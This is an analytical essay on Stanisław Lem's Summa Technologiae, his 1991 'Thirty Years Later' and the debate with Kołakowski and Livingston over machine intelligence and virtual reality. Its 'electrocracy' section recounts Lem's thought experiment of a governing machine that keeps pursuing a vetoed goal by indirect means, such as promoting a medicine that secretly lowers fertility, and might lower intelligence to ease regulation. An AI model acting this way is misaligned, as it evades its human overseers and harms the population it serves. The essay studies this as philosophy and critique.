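# Stanisław Lem's "Thirty Years Later" and the forecasts of Summa Technologiae

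## What Summa Technologiae forecast in 1964

*Summa Technologiae* (1964) is a book of essays on the long-term prospects of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), known abroad mainly for the novel *Solaris*. Its title adapts that of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and its eight chapters range from biological evolution and extraterrestrial civilizations to the redesign of the human body. Two of them concern what people now call artificial intelligence and virtual reality. Lem coined the terms "intellectronics" for the technology of machine intelligence and "phantomatics" for giving people artificial sensations that respond to their actions and that they cannot tell from real ones. He returned to the book in a 1991 essay, "Thirty Years Later", partly to answer the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who had reviewed it critically in 1964.

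Some commentators date these ideas to 1962, and Lem later gave 1963 as the year of writing. The book came out in 1964. Joanna Zylinska's 2013 English translation follows Lem's revised fourth edition of 1974, so its wording may differ in places from the original.

Lem took his framework from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which was then about twenty years old. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system registers the result of its own action and corrects the next one. A thermostat works this way, as does an animal keeping its body temperature steady. Cyberneticians called the steady state homeostasis and a device that maintains it a homeostat. Lem saw technology as continuing the same process by other means. He could therefore discuss brains, factories and governments together as regulators of differing complexity, and most of the intelligent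 machines in the book are also regulators.

### Possibilities and predictions

In the first chapter, Lem sets out to examine developments "guessed and deduced from the premises known to us today", however improbable. He has little interest in how an invention works, but cares about its consequences because people seldom get only what they were aiming for. None of the discoverers of atomic energy, for example, intended to make the destruction of life on Earth possible.

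He then spends much of the chapter on why prediction goes wrong. In 1948 the physicist P. M. S. Blackett, an expert on military strategy, assumed that atomic weapons would stay in the kiloton range up to 1960. Around 1955 specialists expected industrial power from nuclear fusion in the near future. Lem blames several habits of mind. Forecasters extend present technology in a straight line, as people in the nineteenth century did when they imagined a world full of balloons, and they miss new fields that arrive without warning, such as cybernetics. They also treat history as a story with an ending. Lem says that a thinker of the 1930s, if told that two hostile blocs would each be able to annihilate the other by 1960, would have foreseen either total war or total disarmament.

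Looking back, Lem said he had written about what could happen, not what would, so it is fair to ask whether the book contains forecasts at all. He compared it to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. In *Existential Technologies*, Bogna Konior likewise reads the book as an account of broad tendencies in which Lem shows little interest in guessing at particular tools. These descriptions fit much of the book. But claims about what is possible are also safe for a forecaster to make, because hardly any outcome can refute them.

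Lem is often bolder in the text itself. At the start of the chapter on intellectronics, he calls its contents predictions, says they rest on thoroughly researched facts, and rates them as many times more plausible than his pages on alien civilizations. He dates some predictions and states others unconditionally. Checking these is different from checking the thought experiments, where the question is whether anyone could build the device and whether it would have the effects he described.

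### Intellectronics

Lem's case for machine intelligence starts from a shortage of people. He describes science as a channel through which information about the world reaches a civilization. The usual way to widen the channel is to add scientists, but they produce more information, which calls for still more scientists. Lem wrote that the number of scientific journals, then about 100,000, was doubling every fifteen years, and he expected a million by 2000. (His arithmetic is somewhat off, since a tenfold rise at that rate takes fifty years.) By his figures, the number of scientists doubled every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty, so it took eight times as many people to make twice as many discoveries. If the number of scientists kept growing at that rate for about fifty years, every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist.

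The curve therefore has to bend. Lem expected this to happen thirty to seventy years after 1964, between 1994 and 2034, and called the crisis the "megabit bomb". (The Polish text, reprinted as Lem (2019), *Summa technologiae*, has "Bomba megabitowa"; the English translation uses "megabyte".) A society in that position must decide which research to drop, and he thought it would choose badly because nobody can tell beforehand which research will succeed. He compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which a group that buys only half the tickets may win nothing. The comparison fails if taken literally, because half the tickets would almost certainly win close to five hundred prizes. The worry makes more sense where discoveries are few and each matters a great deal, as with Lem's own examples, penicillin and X-rays.

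Lem thought machines could offer a way out of the crisis, but adding artificial scientists would only postpone it, since their number cannot grow for ever either. Victory would require something more radical, such as a machine that far surpassed the human brain, or a method of growing knowledge directly, much as evolution accumulates information in hereditary material without a brain. He also imagined a civilization that gives up the race and encloses itself in an artificial world of its own making, an outcome he counted as a draw.

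Lem credits the idea of an intelligence amplifier, a machine that outdoes the brain, to the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. It would multiply thought as a crane or a digger multiplies its driver's strength. Lem reckons such a machine would have an IQ of 10,000, compared with 180 or 190 for the cleverest people. The number means little, because IQ scores rank people against one another and do not measure a quantity that a machine could multiply. But he goes on to describe a real difficulty in building a machine cleverer than its builder. An engineer who writes out a complete plan of action for a machine thereby sets the limit of its intelligence.

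Lem proposes doing without the plan. A man can jump over a ditch without first calculating the pull of gravity and the strength of his legs. His nervous system does the equivalent of the mathematics, which he could not write down. The amplifier should likewise turn inputs into solutions without a theory. Nobody, including its designer, would know how it did so, but "we will obtain the only thing that is of importance to us: results".

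Engineers call such a device a black box, meaning a system that gives useful outputs although nobody knows the steps it takes to produce them. The black boxes of the time were still simple enough for an engineer to state the mathematical function linking input to output. Lem expected that no one would know this function for later ones, chiefly because no one would need to. He added that a very complex system has no algorithm, in the sense of a repeatable recipe that an observer could use to predict its next state. Such a system may act differently when it is in the same situation a second time.

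Lem is much vaguer about how to build a black box. Experimenters had fed powdered iron to a colony of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, and influenced their movements with a magnet. This gave them a system that had inputs and outputs but whose parts they barely understood. Lem concedes that such trials had brought no breakthrough and that many cyberneticians disliked the approach. His main evidence is the human brain, which people use every day without knowing how it works. The brain proves that a powerful black box can exist, but it doesn't provide a way to make one faster than evolution did, so Lem's cheerful remark that "we are halfway there" looks like bravado.

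### The danger of electrocracy

Lem did not expect these machines to rebel, and he was more worried about a machine that did its job. He traced the idea of a robot revolt to an old satanic myth. He also thought no one would bother to build artificial people, just as physicists who can turn mercury into gold have no reason to do it.

Lem examines a proposal by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in industry, for a steel mill with a "brain" that would keep production in balance through every disturbance of supply, demand or labour. Beer modelled the mill on a living organism, for which the only measure of success is survival, and this raises the question of whether the mill may destroy its competitors. Beer placed a board of owners above the brain to make the general decisions. Lem thinks this settles very little. The brain still makes moral decisions whenever it lays off workers or cuts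 their pay to improve efficiency, and if it has to refer each of those decisions to a manager, it no longer regulates itself. Nobody can question it about the consequences either, because nobody knows its inner states. One regulator could bring down a whole economy by doing its job so well that it bankrupts all its rivals.

Lem then supposes that the state sets a larger black box over the others and writes labour law, fair competition and full employment into its program. He calls government by machine "electrocracy". Such a regulator learns from its errors, so it may at first lead the country through a series of terrible crises. Lem grants that it might eventually know far more than all the economists of capitalism put together, and he assumes this in his main example.

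The regulator has to protect the standard of living, and it calculates that the population is growing too fast. It receives data about a chemical that is harmless to health but makes women fertile on only a few days a year. The efficient course is to add the chemical to the water supply secretly, since people who knew would drink from wells. The designers foresaw this, so their program requires the regulator to announce every change it intends, and a human advisory body can veto it. The advisers stop the plan. But the goal remains, and after a few vetoes the regulator moves on to less direct means, such as encouraging late marriage or rewarding small families.

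The machine detects that the birth rate falls where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay, and it reports the correlation, as its program requires. The advisers test the medicine on animals, find no effect on fertility and drop the matter. But the medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility only in combination with a second mutation, which comes from a popular baldness remedy. The tests miss the effect because the animals are not given that remedy. The machine has withheld no information, since it has none about genes. It has found a correlation that serves its goal, so it promotes the medicine by every means available.

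Lem suggests that after a hundred years of such adjustments, every sixth child might grow a short tail. No rule forbade this, because no one had thought of it. He also mentions a worse possibility, that the machine might lower the general level of intelligence, since clever people make a society harder to regulate. The tails would be a by-product with no effect on regulation, but lower intelligence would make regulation easier, so if one way of lowering it were banned, the machine would search for another. Lem argues that no set of rules written in advance can cover every such outcome.

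He admits that the example is crude. It also assumes that a single regulator has influence over water, medicine and marriage, and that advisers look at each proposal in isolation. A sensible state could avoid both. But the argument requires only a goal that leaves out something people care about, pursued by a method that no one can inspect.

Lem has further reasons for keeping machines out of government. A regulator needs to give each part of a system only the information required for its work, but people want to know about the whole. Societies also change their goals, so a machine that shares them at the start will sooner or later work against them. And if the machine must leave some feature of the system alone (Lem's example is private ownership), force may be the only way left to keep the system stable. He would let machines handle particular economic and administrative tasks, and he wants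 researchers to use them to model social processes, as "an experimental training ground for the scientists", but decisions "should always remain in human hands". He does not explain how letting machines handle particular tasks fits with his steel mill example, where a limited task already involved moral choices.

### Phantomatics

In the chapter on phantomatics, Lem asks whether anyone could create an artificial reality that a person inside it could not distinguish from the natural one. He begins with a man on a veranda who looks at a garden and smells a rose. Lem supposes that every impulse in the man's sensory nerves is recorded, on several hundred thousand tracks at once. Later the man lies in a bath of lukewarm water in a dark room while a machine plays the recording back into the same nerves, and he sees the garden and smells the rose again. This is not yet phantomatics, because the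 recording is fixed. If he tried to get up and grab the railing, his hand would close on air. A film has the same limitation, and so do the electrodes that carry science fiction heroes to Mars, largely regardless of where the wires are attached.

In phantomatics proper, the machine sends stimuli to the senses, picks up the impulses with which the brain responds, and alters the next stimuli within a fraction of a second. When the user turns his head in a pharaoh's throne room, the back of the room must come into view. No program could list everything he might do, so the machine holds only a general theme, such as "Egypt in the days of the eleventh dynasty", and a stock of facts from which it composes the scene as he goes along. Lem points out that a dreaming brain already produces landscapes and crowds of talkative strangers by itself. He also requires that the user be unable to leave the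 fiction, unlike someone who hires a castle and a troupe of actors to reign as king of France and can always walk out of the gate.

All this belongs to peripheral phantomatics, in which the machine reaches the brain only through the senses. It supplies facts, as the real world does, and the user remains free to interpret them. (The English version says it acts on the brain "directly", but Lem's Polish has "pośrednim", meaning indirect, which the argument requires.) A bank clerk who asks to be Napoleon will see Napoleon's face in the mirror, but he will speak French to his marshals only if he already knows it. A bad poet can receive the Nobel Prize in the machine but still can't write a good poem there. Central phantomatics bypasses the senses and directly stimulates the parts of the brain that produce pleasant sensations or ecstasy. Lem cites James Olds and Peter Milner, whose rats pressed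 a pedal as often as eight thousand times an hour to stimulate their own brains. He classes central phantomatics with alcohol and drugs and denies that it could ever be an art.

Lem had larger hopes for the peripheral form. He expected it to train pilots and surgeons, test future astronauts, who would not know whether the flight was real, and give visual experience to many blind people, so entertainment might prove a marginal use. He also foresaw illegal machines, and murderers who would claim they had thought the killing was a vision. He set two limits. Only one real person could be inside a vision at a time, as in a dream, which made the phantomatic world one of "total solitude". And no civilization could move into it entirely, because that would be a pleasant form of suicide within one generation.

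### Has the session ended?

Summa Technologiae describes a machine that can imitate any experience, including the end of a session. In Lem's example, a customer orders a trip to the Rockies, enjoys it and wakes up. An attendant takes off the electrodes and shows him to the door, and he steps out into an earthquake as a saucer full of Martians comes down from the sky. The attendant and the door were part of the simulation. He then finds himself back in the chair, where a technician explains that this was a higher-level program. He goes home to bed, and the next day he discovers that an old wartime shell has blown up his office. The explosion might be real, or it might be more of the simulation. Lem predicted that psychiatrists would meet patients with a new obsession, the fear that they had never left the simulation.

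Lem considers how a user could check whether he is in the real world, and finds a way for the machine to defeat nearly every check. A hundred squats should leave the user sweating and short of breath, which a machine connected only to his nerves cannot produce, but a better machine could add carbon dioxide to the air he breathes. Private knowledge is more promising because the machine cannot read memories. If a desk drawer that always sticks now slides open, the user seems to have exposed the illusion, until his wife comes in and says that she had the carpenter mend it that morning. Confiding in an old friend is a mistake, because the friend may be part of the vision and the conversation would reveal to the machine what it has to disguise. The user can establish a high probability that he is in the real world, but never certainty.

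The remaining option is conversation. The user calls on a philosopher or psychologist he knows and draws him into a discussion, on the theory that a machine able to imitate an intelligent speaker must be much more complex than one that stages a Martian landing. Lem makes two remarks about the difficulty of such imitation that do not quite agree. A few pages earlier, he says that a Miss World is easier to imitate than Einstein, for whom the machine would need intelligence equal to a genius's. This ties the difficulty to the person's brilliance and implies that ordinary talk is easy to imitate. In the passage about the philosopher, he says that a machine that creates people is incomparably harder to build than one for excursions. In 1991 he corrected the assumption behind the Miss World remark.

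Lem already had the material for that correction in his chapter on intellectronics, which discusses the test that the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a questioner has to judge from the answers alone whether they come from a human being or a machine. Lem imagines a gigantic gramophone that holds a hundred trillion recorded replies and understands none of them. He says the questioner could expose it by telling it a joke and later asking it to repeat the joke in its own words. To pass, the gramophone would need recordings of entire conversations, which the solar system probably could not contain. Its designer therefore has to add a memory, then the ability to recognise one question in several wordings, then powers of inference, until after ten thousand models the gramophone has become a regular intelligent machine. Passing this test does not take an Einstein,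 since almost anybody can retell a joke.

He also did not think the test would protect the user for long. He compared the contest with the phantomatic machine to chess, at which the computers of the time beat mediocre players and lost to excellent ones. He wrote that computers would in the future beat every human at chess, and that phantomatic machines would likewise defeat every user.

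## The 1991 essay and its case against Kołakowski

"Thirty Years Later" answers a long review of *Summa Technologiae* that Leszek Kołakowski (1927–2009) had published twenty-seven years earlier. The review, "Informacja i utopia" ("Information and Utopia"), appeared in the November 1964 issue of *Twórczość*, then the leading Polish literary monthly. Kołakowski was a historian of philosophy who had started out as a militant young Marxist, but by then the Communist Party called him a "revisionist". According to Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018), Kołakowski praised the intellectual qualities of *Summa Technologiae* and admitted that he could not evaluate it properly, but several things in it annoyed him.

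### The review of 1964

In *Kołakowski i Lem*, a Warsaw master's thesis on the quarrel, Kolwas (2010) finds three complaints in the review. Kołakowski's main one was that Lem had mixed solid information about science with fantastic ideas about the future, so that a reader might be unable to tell the fairy tale from the facts. He complained that Lem wrote about the fantasies as if they were plans for a new bridge over the Vistula. Kołakowski thought science fiction was useful for showing people that the fixed features of their world might be otherwise, but he objected to presenting it as something within reach. In Poland, he wrote, people dreamed of a telephone that worked between Warsaw and the suburb of Pruszków, lifts that ran for weeks without a fault, glue that stuck and razor blades that shaved.

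The joke shows that Poland was short of razor blades, which has no bearing on whether anyone could build a phantomatic machine. But the complaint about tone is partly justified, because Lem presented some of his improbable ideas as predictions.

Kołakowski also called Lem "a brilliant ideologist of scientist technocracy", where "scientist" means believing that science can answer everything. He was referring to Lem's conviction that every real problem has, in principle, a technical solution, which leaves no room for metaphysical questions. He granted that the book describes many dangers and conflicts. Lem had accepted that unverifiable beliefs can do people good, since a charm may remove warts if the patient believes in it. But he expected drugs to replace such beliefs in this role, and he thought religions regulated whole societies poorly.

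Kołakowski used Lem's governing machine to argue against him. People set the machine's goals and have reasons for refusing to give it full power, and no experiment could correct either the goals or the reasons. Kołakowski concluded that both are ultimately metaphysical and so, by Lem's reasoning, should be as harmful as mystical speculation. This is the best argument in the review, because Lem's case against electrocracy depends on such values. If a regulator met every target but every sixth child grew a tail, people could condemn the result only by a standard that nobody had written into the program.

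Kołakowski's remaining complaint was that Lem overrated cybernetics and its influence on culture. Lem had argued that literature was in crisis because cybernetics could describe human behaviour more exactly than novelists could. Kołakowski replied that in that case the crisis should have begun with Hippocrates, because physicians have been describing people ever since. The two later argued in the German press about technology and literature. Lem cut the chapter on the subject from later editions, and told an interviewer in the 1980s that he regretted it.

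At the end of the review, Kołakowski took up the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's question of what is left of philosophy after the results of modern science. His answer was that everything that had been there before remained. According to Kolwas, Kołakowski saw science's task as explaining the world and philosophy's as understanding it in the light of values, and did not think the results of one could settle the questions of the other.

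Lem first replied in 1965, in a discussion of the book in the journal *Studia Filozoficzne*. He said he was an ideologist of technocracy only in the sense that a man in a dinghy on the open sea is a devoted believer in oars. For the 1984 edition he wrote an afterword, "Twenty Years Later", which the English translation leaves out. In 1989 Kołakowski reprinted his review unchanged in *Pochwała niekonsekwencji* ("In Praise of Inconsistency"), a collection of his scattered writings from 1955 to 1968. Leś (2015), in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie*, traces much of Lem's bitterness to this reprint. Lem revised his book from edition to edition and kept adding commentaries, and he could not forgive a critic who left a decades-old opinion unrevised. His resentment is understandable but not quite fair, since readers of such a collection expect to find what its author thought at the time.

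### The reply

"Thirty Years Later" came out in the sixth 1991 issue of *Wiedza i Życie* ("Knowledge and Life"), a popular science magazine. Peter Swirski's English translation appeared in *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* in 1997, and a Polish collection of Lem's essays reprinted the original in 2003. Majewski estimates that about half of the text consists of excerpts from *Summa Technologiae*.

Nearly all of the essay concerns virtual reality. *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* (Yee, 1998), a review of the English volume, describes the essay simply as a look back at the predictions about virtual reality. Lem brings in artificial intelligence twice, when he discusses simulated people and when he compares phantomatics to chess programs. The argument against Kołakowski, as Majewski, Kolwas and others report it, does not involve the intelligence amplifier, the black boxes or electrocracy.

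Lem begins with the failures of futurology, the study of the future that became fashionable after *Summa Technologiae* appeared. According to Kolwas, Lem recalled that the subject was not yet popular in 1964 and that he did not fully know what he was doing. Kołakowski later complained that Lem made only two exceptions to this record of failure, himself and the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. By opening this way, Lem invites readers to judge him as a forecaster, a role he declined elsewhere.

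Kolwas has a plausible explanation for the change. Kołakowski had treated the machines in the book as fairy tales, and the surest way to prove that a machine is possible is to point to one that exists. Lem therefore had to wait until somebody built one. The defence works for phantomatics, if virtual reality is an instance of it, but offers little support for the other technologies in the book.

Virtual reality in 1991 usually meant a helmet with a small display in front of the eyes and a glove that tracked hand movements. Jaron Lanier, who had written computer games, coined the term in the mid-1980s. His company VPL Research, registered in California in 1985, was the first to make a business of such equipment, according to Kocikowski's *Kilka luźnych uwag o potrzebie pilnej “korekty dietetycznej” w wybranych obszarach humanistyki*. By the time Lem wrote, anyone with enough money could buy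 a system.

The philosopher Paisley Livingston gives the fullest account of what Lem made of these machines. *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back* (Livingston 1996) reports that Lem's forecast simply assumed it would be possible to produce stimuli no one could distinguish from those of ordinary perception. Lem says that "in the meantime this has already happened", though with some imperfections, because such things take time. His example is a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle, so vivid that the passenger may have to use the real airsickness bag provided. Lem asks, "Does not this suffice to prove my predictions accurate?"

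The simulated flight does not confirm Lem's strong prediction, that of an illusion nobody can detect. It shows that images alone can make a person nauseous. The usual explanation of simulator sickness is that the eyes register movement that the inner ear does not, but a perfect phantomatic machine would deceive both. A passenger who reaches for a real bag also knows that he is in a simulation.

Lem's other example is better. W-Industries, a British maker of virtual reality machines for amusement arcades, did not let its employees drive a car for half an hour after a simulated drive. Kolwas thinks this is enough to show that the problems Lem described are real, because it means people could confuse the simulation with reality. The rule does suggest that a simulation can affect people after it ends, but the danger probably lay in their reflexes. A driver who has got used to a machine's delays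 and harmless crashes may react wrongly on the road without doubting that the road is real.

Lem used such cases to answer the remark about Merleau-Ponty, writing that technology's invasion of the domain of philosophical doctrines "has become a fact". As Kolwas reconstructs his reasoning, if a person can mistake a phantomatic world for the real one, nobody can be certain of being in the real one. People can only estimate how likely it is, and the estimate depends on the equipment's "phantomatic potential", or how good an illusion it can produce. The answer to a question that philosophers had considered their own would then depend partly on the state of engineering.

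The critic Małgorzata Szpakowska noticed that Kołakowski had made a similar point in an essay on the theory of knowledge, where he said that the mere possibility of a deceiving demon is enough to call knowledge into question. Kolwas infers that Kołakowski should have accepted Lem's point. But the remark can support Kołakowski equally well. If the mere possibility is enough, then René Descartes's argument was already complete in 1641, when he imagined such a demon, and a working machine adds nothing to it.

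A more modest version of Lem's claim still holds. A customer who has just paid for a phantomatic session has a specific reason, which Descartes's reader lacks, to wonder whether the attendant showing him out is real. How seriously he should take that doubt depends on what the machines of his day can do, which is an engineering question.

Lem also criticized Kołakowski personally. Majewski reports that Lem alluded to Kołakowski's enthusiasm for communism in the 1950s, accused him of never taking the trouble to learn what technology had achieved, and said that his position still rested on "infallibilitas philosophica", the infallibility of philosophers. Lem ended with a joke about the title of Kołakowski's 1989 collection, saying that the apostle of inconsistency had calmly repeated in it that everything in Summa Technologiae about phantomatics was a sham. Majewski thinks the whole conflict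 arose from a misunderstanding, because Kołakowski's review mixed praise and criticism and Lem saw only condemnation.

### What Lem conceded

Alongside the triumphant passages, Lem admitted that the images of 1991 were crude. The computer had to respond to every movement of the glove without delay, which left little time to draw the scene. As Livingston relates, programmers had to simplify the scene so drastically that anyone could see it was artificial. Lem expected better hardware to solve this, much as high-resolution television was improving on the ordinary kind. He also conceded that "phantomatic abduction", in which the machine would carry a person off into an illusion, was for the time being "nothing more than a possibility". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that indistinguishable stimuli had already arrived.

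Lem's most interesting admission corrects his 1964 remark about Miss World and Einstein. He had assumed that only genius would be difficult to model. Ordinary people say mostly predictable things, so he thought a machine could mimic them, and a user who wanted to know whether he was inside an illusion would have to find a genius and talk to him. In 1991 Lem called this a mistake, because no machine of the day could reproduce a conversation with any competent speaker, however unoriginal.

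The correction links the two halves of his forecast. A phantomatic machine can show an empty landscape without understanding anything, but most of the scenes Lem had imagined contain people, such as the friend in whom the user confides or the wife who explains about the carpenter. If every one of them needs something like a human mind, phantomatics cannot be complete until intellectronics has mostly succeeded. Until then, the user can expose the illusion by chatting with the first person he meets.

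Lem did not expect this way out to last. He returned to his comparison with chess programs, which still could not beat the best human players but would one day beat everyone. They had nearly reached that level since 1964, so the analogy was stronger than when he first used it.

However, the comparison with chess has a weak point. Chess has fixed rules and a definite result, so a programmer can measure each improvement by counting wins. In conversation, a person who suspects an illusion can ask about anything and needs to catch only one mistake. Lem could reasonably infer from chess that a machine's present failures are no guide to its permanent limits, but he could not infer how long conversation would take.

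Lem was firmer about what would happen if the machines did succeed. Enthusiasts of the time imagined a whole society living among simulations, and he replied that "no civilization can phantomize itself one hundred percent". The essay explains why he had in 1964 called such a move suicide. If an enormous system of apparatus fed and tended everybody while they enjoyed the illusion that all their wishes had come true, they might live like this for years, but they would have no children and so would be the last generation. Lem called this a form of collective euthanasia. The argument draws on his insistence that matter exists whether or not anyone perceives it, and that only one of the competing physical theories about it can be right.

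As a limit on civilizations, this rules out only a complete and permanent retreat. A society could have nine-tenths of its members under the machines at any moment and let them out in turn to raise families. A system able to keep whole populations alive might also manage conception and birth. That would hardly be beyond the engineering Lem imagines in Summa Technologiae, which has a chapter on redesigning the human body. His point is strongest as a reminder that somebody, or something, must still deal with the outside world.

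### Who came first

Lem spends much of the essay claiming priority. He complains that books about virtual reality are multiplying like rabbits, while only his own readers know the word "phantomatics". According to Leś, he was particularly annoyed that a publisher had paid the American writer Howard Rheingold a large dollar advance for a book on the subject.

Rheingold's *Virtual Reality* (1991), which Kocikowski cites as an example of good journalism, reports on equipment that already existed. Lem had described the idea long before, without any equipment to look at. He also preceded the engineers. Miczka, in *Rzeczywistość wirtualna*, counts the American Myron Krueger among the first to develop the technique. In 1969, five years after *Summa Technologiae*, Krueger worked on a room in which a moving walkway carried the visitor about while the visitor's position controlled a graphic display.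 Smuszkiewicz (2006), in *Droga do cyberpunku*, likewise treats Lem as the beginning of a tradition that leads to William Gibson's novels and *The Matrix*.

Lem preceded Rheingold, but the idea is older than both. Livingston names several earlier versions, including the shadows in Plato's cave, a cinematic illusion in Georges Duhamel's *Scènes de la vie future* (1930) and Adolfo Bioy Casares's novel *La invención de Morel* (1940). The German text *Gefälschte Welt* adds the "house of deceptions of the senses" from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* and calls it a cinema of the year 1624.

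Most of these fail Lem's own test for phantomatics, because the illusion does not respond to the person who experiences it. Morel's machine, for instance, records a week in the lives of a group of people on an island and plays it back forever, and a visitor can walk among them without their noticing him. Descartes's demon would presumably respond to everything, but Descartes had no need to explain how it worked. Lem's contribution was to describe the illusion as the work of a machine with a feedback loop, and to ask what people would do with it and how they might try to detect it. He had tried the idea a little earlier, in a story from the beginning of the 1960s in which a Professor Corcoran keeps electronic brains in chests and feeds them impulses from a revolving drum. The brains take these impulses for a world.

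It is also uncertain how closely phantomatics corresponds to virtual reality. Lipski (2025), in *Metafizyka światów fantomatycznych Stanisława Lema*, points out that *Summa Technologiae* describes five techniques under this heading, and that a headset is at best an early stage of one of them, peripheral phantomatics. Calling the chapter a prediction of virtual reality therefore simplifies what Lem was doing, although Lem made the same simplification himself when he wanted to refute Kołakowski.

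The people Lem accused of overlooking him had some excuse. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* recalls his admission that *Summa Technologiae* "sank without a trace" when it first appeared, and a complete English translation did not come out until 2013. The scholar N. Katherine Hayles, whom Leś cites, largely blames Lem for the delay, because he responded to translation proposals with bluster and doubted that American translators were up to the task. When the essay appeared in English in 1997, the reviewer in Complete Review's *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* thought it a questionable choice, because English readers had not had a chance to read the book it defends.

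Lem was still claiming priority in a later interview, where he praised George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of ideas about machine intelligence, but protested that Dyson had published it thirty years after him. Leś observes that Dyson was developing an essay that the English writer Samuel Butler had published in 1863, a century before *Summa Technologiae*. In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly likewise points to a precursor of Lem's work. He recalls the story of Corcoran's chests and then remarks that the Bible was ahead of it by millennia.

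## The objections and Lem's partial retreat, 1991 to 1996

Kołakowski replied in the December 1991 issue of *Wiedza i Życie* with a letter headed "Lemowi" ("To Lem"). According to Kolwas's summary, he denied that virtual reality had refuted him. He had never said that illusion-making could not progress, only that an illusion nobody could tell from reality was fantastic, and the machines of 1991 did not produce one. His example was an erotic session with the film star Greta Garbo in her youth, in which the customer would not notice anything wrong. He wrote that "one will have to wait" for that.

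The example is well chosen because a simulated Garbo would have to convince the customer's sense of touch as well as his eyes, and she would have to respond like a person, which Lem had just admitted no machine could do. Kołakowski was also applying Lem's own standard, since Lem had defined phantomatics as an illusion that nobody can detect.

Kolwas asks whether Kołakowski, in writing "one will have to wait", was mocking the idea or conceding that it was feasible but too distant to interest him. If only time separates the customer from Garbo, phantomatics is a very distant engineering project, not a fairy tale. Kołakowski had once compared Lem to a little boy digging, and Kolwas wonders whether the boy is still in the sandpit or has got further than the adults expected.

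Much of the letter was personal. In the passages that Majewski quotes, Kołakowski says that fame and fortune go to the lesser prophet who arrives on time, not to the one who is thirty years early, and that "sad is the fate of minds too sharp". He calls the belief that philosophers are infallible absurd and says he had often mocked it. He also says that vanity is common, but that "the art of vanity lies in not showing it". Lem had described the 1964 review as criticism with a little honey on it, while Kołakowski thought it was honey with a little criticism.

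Lem answered in February 1992 with "Kołakowskiemu" ("To Kołakowski"). Kolwas cites the reply for Kołakowski's remark that the galaxies of their thinking were very far apart, and took his thesis title from that phrase. Kołakowski repeated his old charges in a book of interviews published in 2008, two years after Lem's death.

### Four versions of the forecast

Livingston agreed with Lem about a good deal, but in December 1996 he reached much the same verdict on virtual reality as Kołakowski had in his letter, which he does not mention. He argues that Lem's forecast was never a single claim that a machine could confirm, and he distinguishes four:

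- A perfect illusion is logically possible. "Perfect" means that the person experiencing it cannot recognise that it is artificial.
- The laws of physics, biology and psychology also allow a perfect illusion, and people will one day build a machine that produces it.
- The laws of nature allow a perfect illusion, and people will one day build machines that approximate it for some experiences, such as the sights and sounds of things other than people.
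- The claim about approximations was an original prediction, and it has now almost come true.

Logical possibility requires only that the description contain no contradiction. Kołakowski could have granted that much without changing his mind, because a fairy tale can also be consistent.

The claim that someone will build the perfect machine is much bolder, and the best evidence for it would be a working machine. Livingston cannot see how the equipment of 1991 could confirm it even imperfectly, since Lem himself said that anyone could recognise the scenes as artificial. This is slightly too strict, because partial success can be some evidence that full success is possible, as gliders were for powered flight. But the evidence is weak here, because the remaining problems were of a different kind: better screens would not supply taste or touch, let alone a conversation. Lem also set no date for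 the perfect machine, so its absence in any given year could not refute him.

Helmets and gloves show that people can build approximations. But Livingston points out that the third claim on his list combines this modest forecast with a very strong statement about what nature allows, and that the equipment supports only the forecast. Kołakowski said he had never denied that part.

Lem could not settle for approximations, because most of his speculation concerns a person who cannot tell whether the session has ended. A passenger on the simulated helicopter flight can tell, because he can compare what he sees with what he touches and can take the helmet off. Lem was right that such simulators would come, but they raise none of the doubts that were supposed to trouble philosophers. A perfect machine would raise those doubts, but Lem has no such machine to show Kołakowski.

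Livingston finds that Lem alternates between these positions. Lem concedes that no machine can hold a conversation, but then describes a user who can trust nobody, because anyone he asks may be part of the machine's deception. To simulate those people, the machine would have to be able to converse.

Livingston also notices that Lem had changed the equipment. The machine in *Summa Technologiae* fed impulses directly into the nerves, whereas a helmet shows pictures to the eyes. Livingston thinks the nerve machine greatly exaggerates how far technology can control experience, and that the helmet, the only one of the two that existed, has very little control. This matters for the forecast because a manufacturer can improve the picture in a helmet for decades without learning how to send signals into the nerves.

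### The scratched compact-disc player

Livingston also questions whether a perfect illusion is possible at all. Lem assumed that the machine controls only what a person perceives and leaves his thoughts alone. It can show him the view from the Eiffel Tower, but the belief that he is standing on it has to come from him. Livingston doubts that perception and thought are so separate. In some of Lem's own fiction, such as the novels *Eden* and *Fiasco*, characters fail to make sense of what they see because they lack the concepts for it. Livingston therefore asks how a machine could produce convincing sights without taking account of the viewer's concepts.

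He imagines four people who walk into a room and see a compact-disc player. The first has no idea what it is, the second mistakes it for an amplifier, and the third recognises it as a CD player. The fourth recognises it as John's old CD player, back from the repair shop and still with the scratch that Tommy made. All four receive the same light, so the differences must come from what they know. Any realistic CD player would deceive the first three, but John's friend expects to see the scratch.

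A programmer might reply that the machine need only copy John's real CD player, including the scratch. Livingston therefore adds a visitor who wrongly believes that John's CD player is old and scratched. An accurate copy would not match what this visitor expects, so Livingston concludes that the machine must reproduce the mistake. To deceive someone reliably, it would need an accurate record of all his relevant beliefs, including the false ones. Livingston calls this mind-reading, and he thinks well-established science strongly suggests it is impossible. In that case nobody can build the perfect machine, and even the claim about approximations fails as he words it, because it begins with the statement that nature allows a perfect illusion.

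The argument goes wrong in the case of the mistaken visitor. If he went to John's actual house, he would find a CD player without a scratch there too, and he would suppose that he had misremembered or that John had bought a new one, not that the house was an illusion. Reality often contradicts people's expectations, so an illusion can do so without being detected. One that always matched them would be more suspicious. Livingston's own definition requires only that the user be unable to recognise that the illusion is artificial.

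The other visitors also weaken his argument. The real room contains no record of anybody's beliefs, but each of the four sees it differently because he interprets the same light through his own concepts. A machine that sent the same light to their eyes should produce the same four ways of seeing the room.

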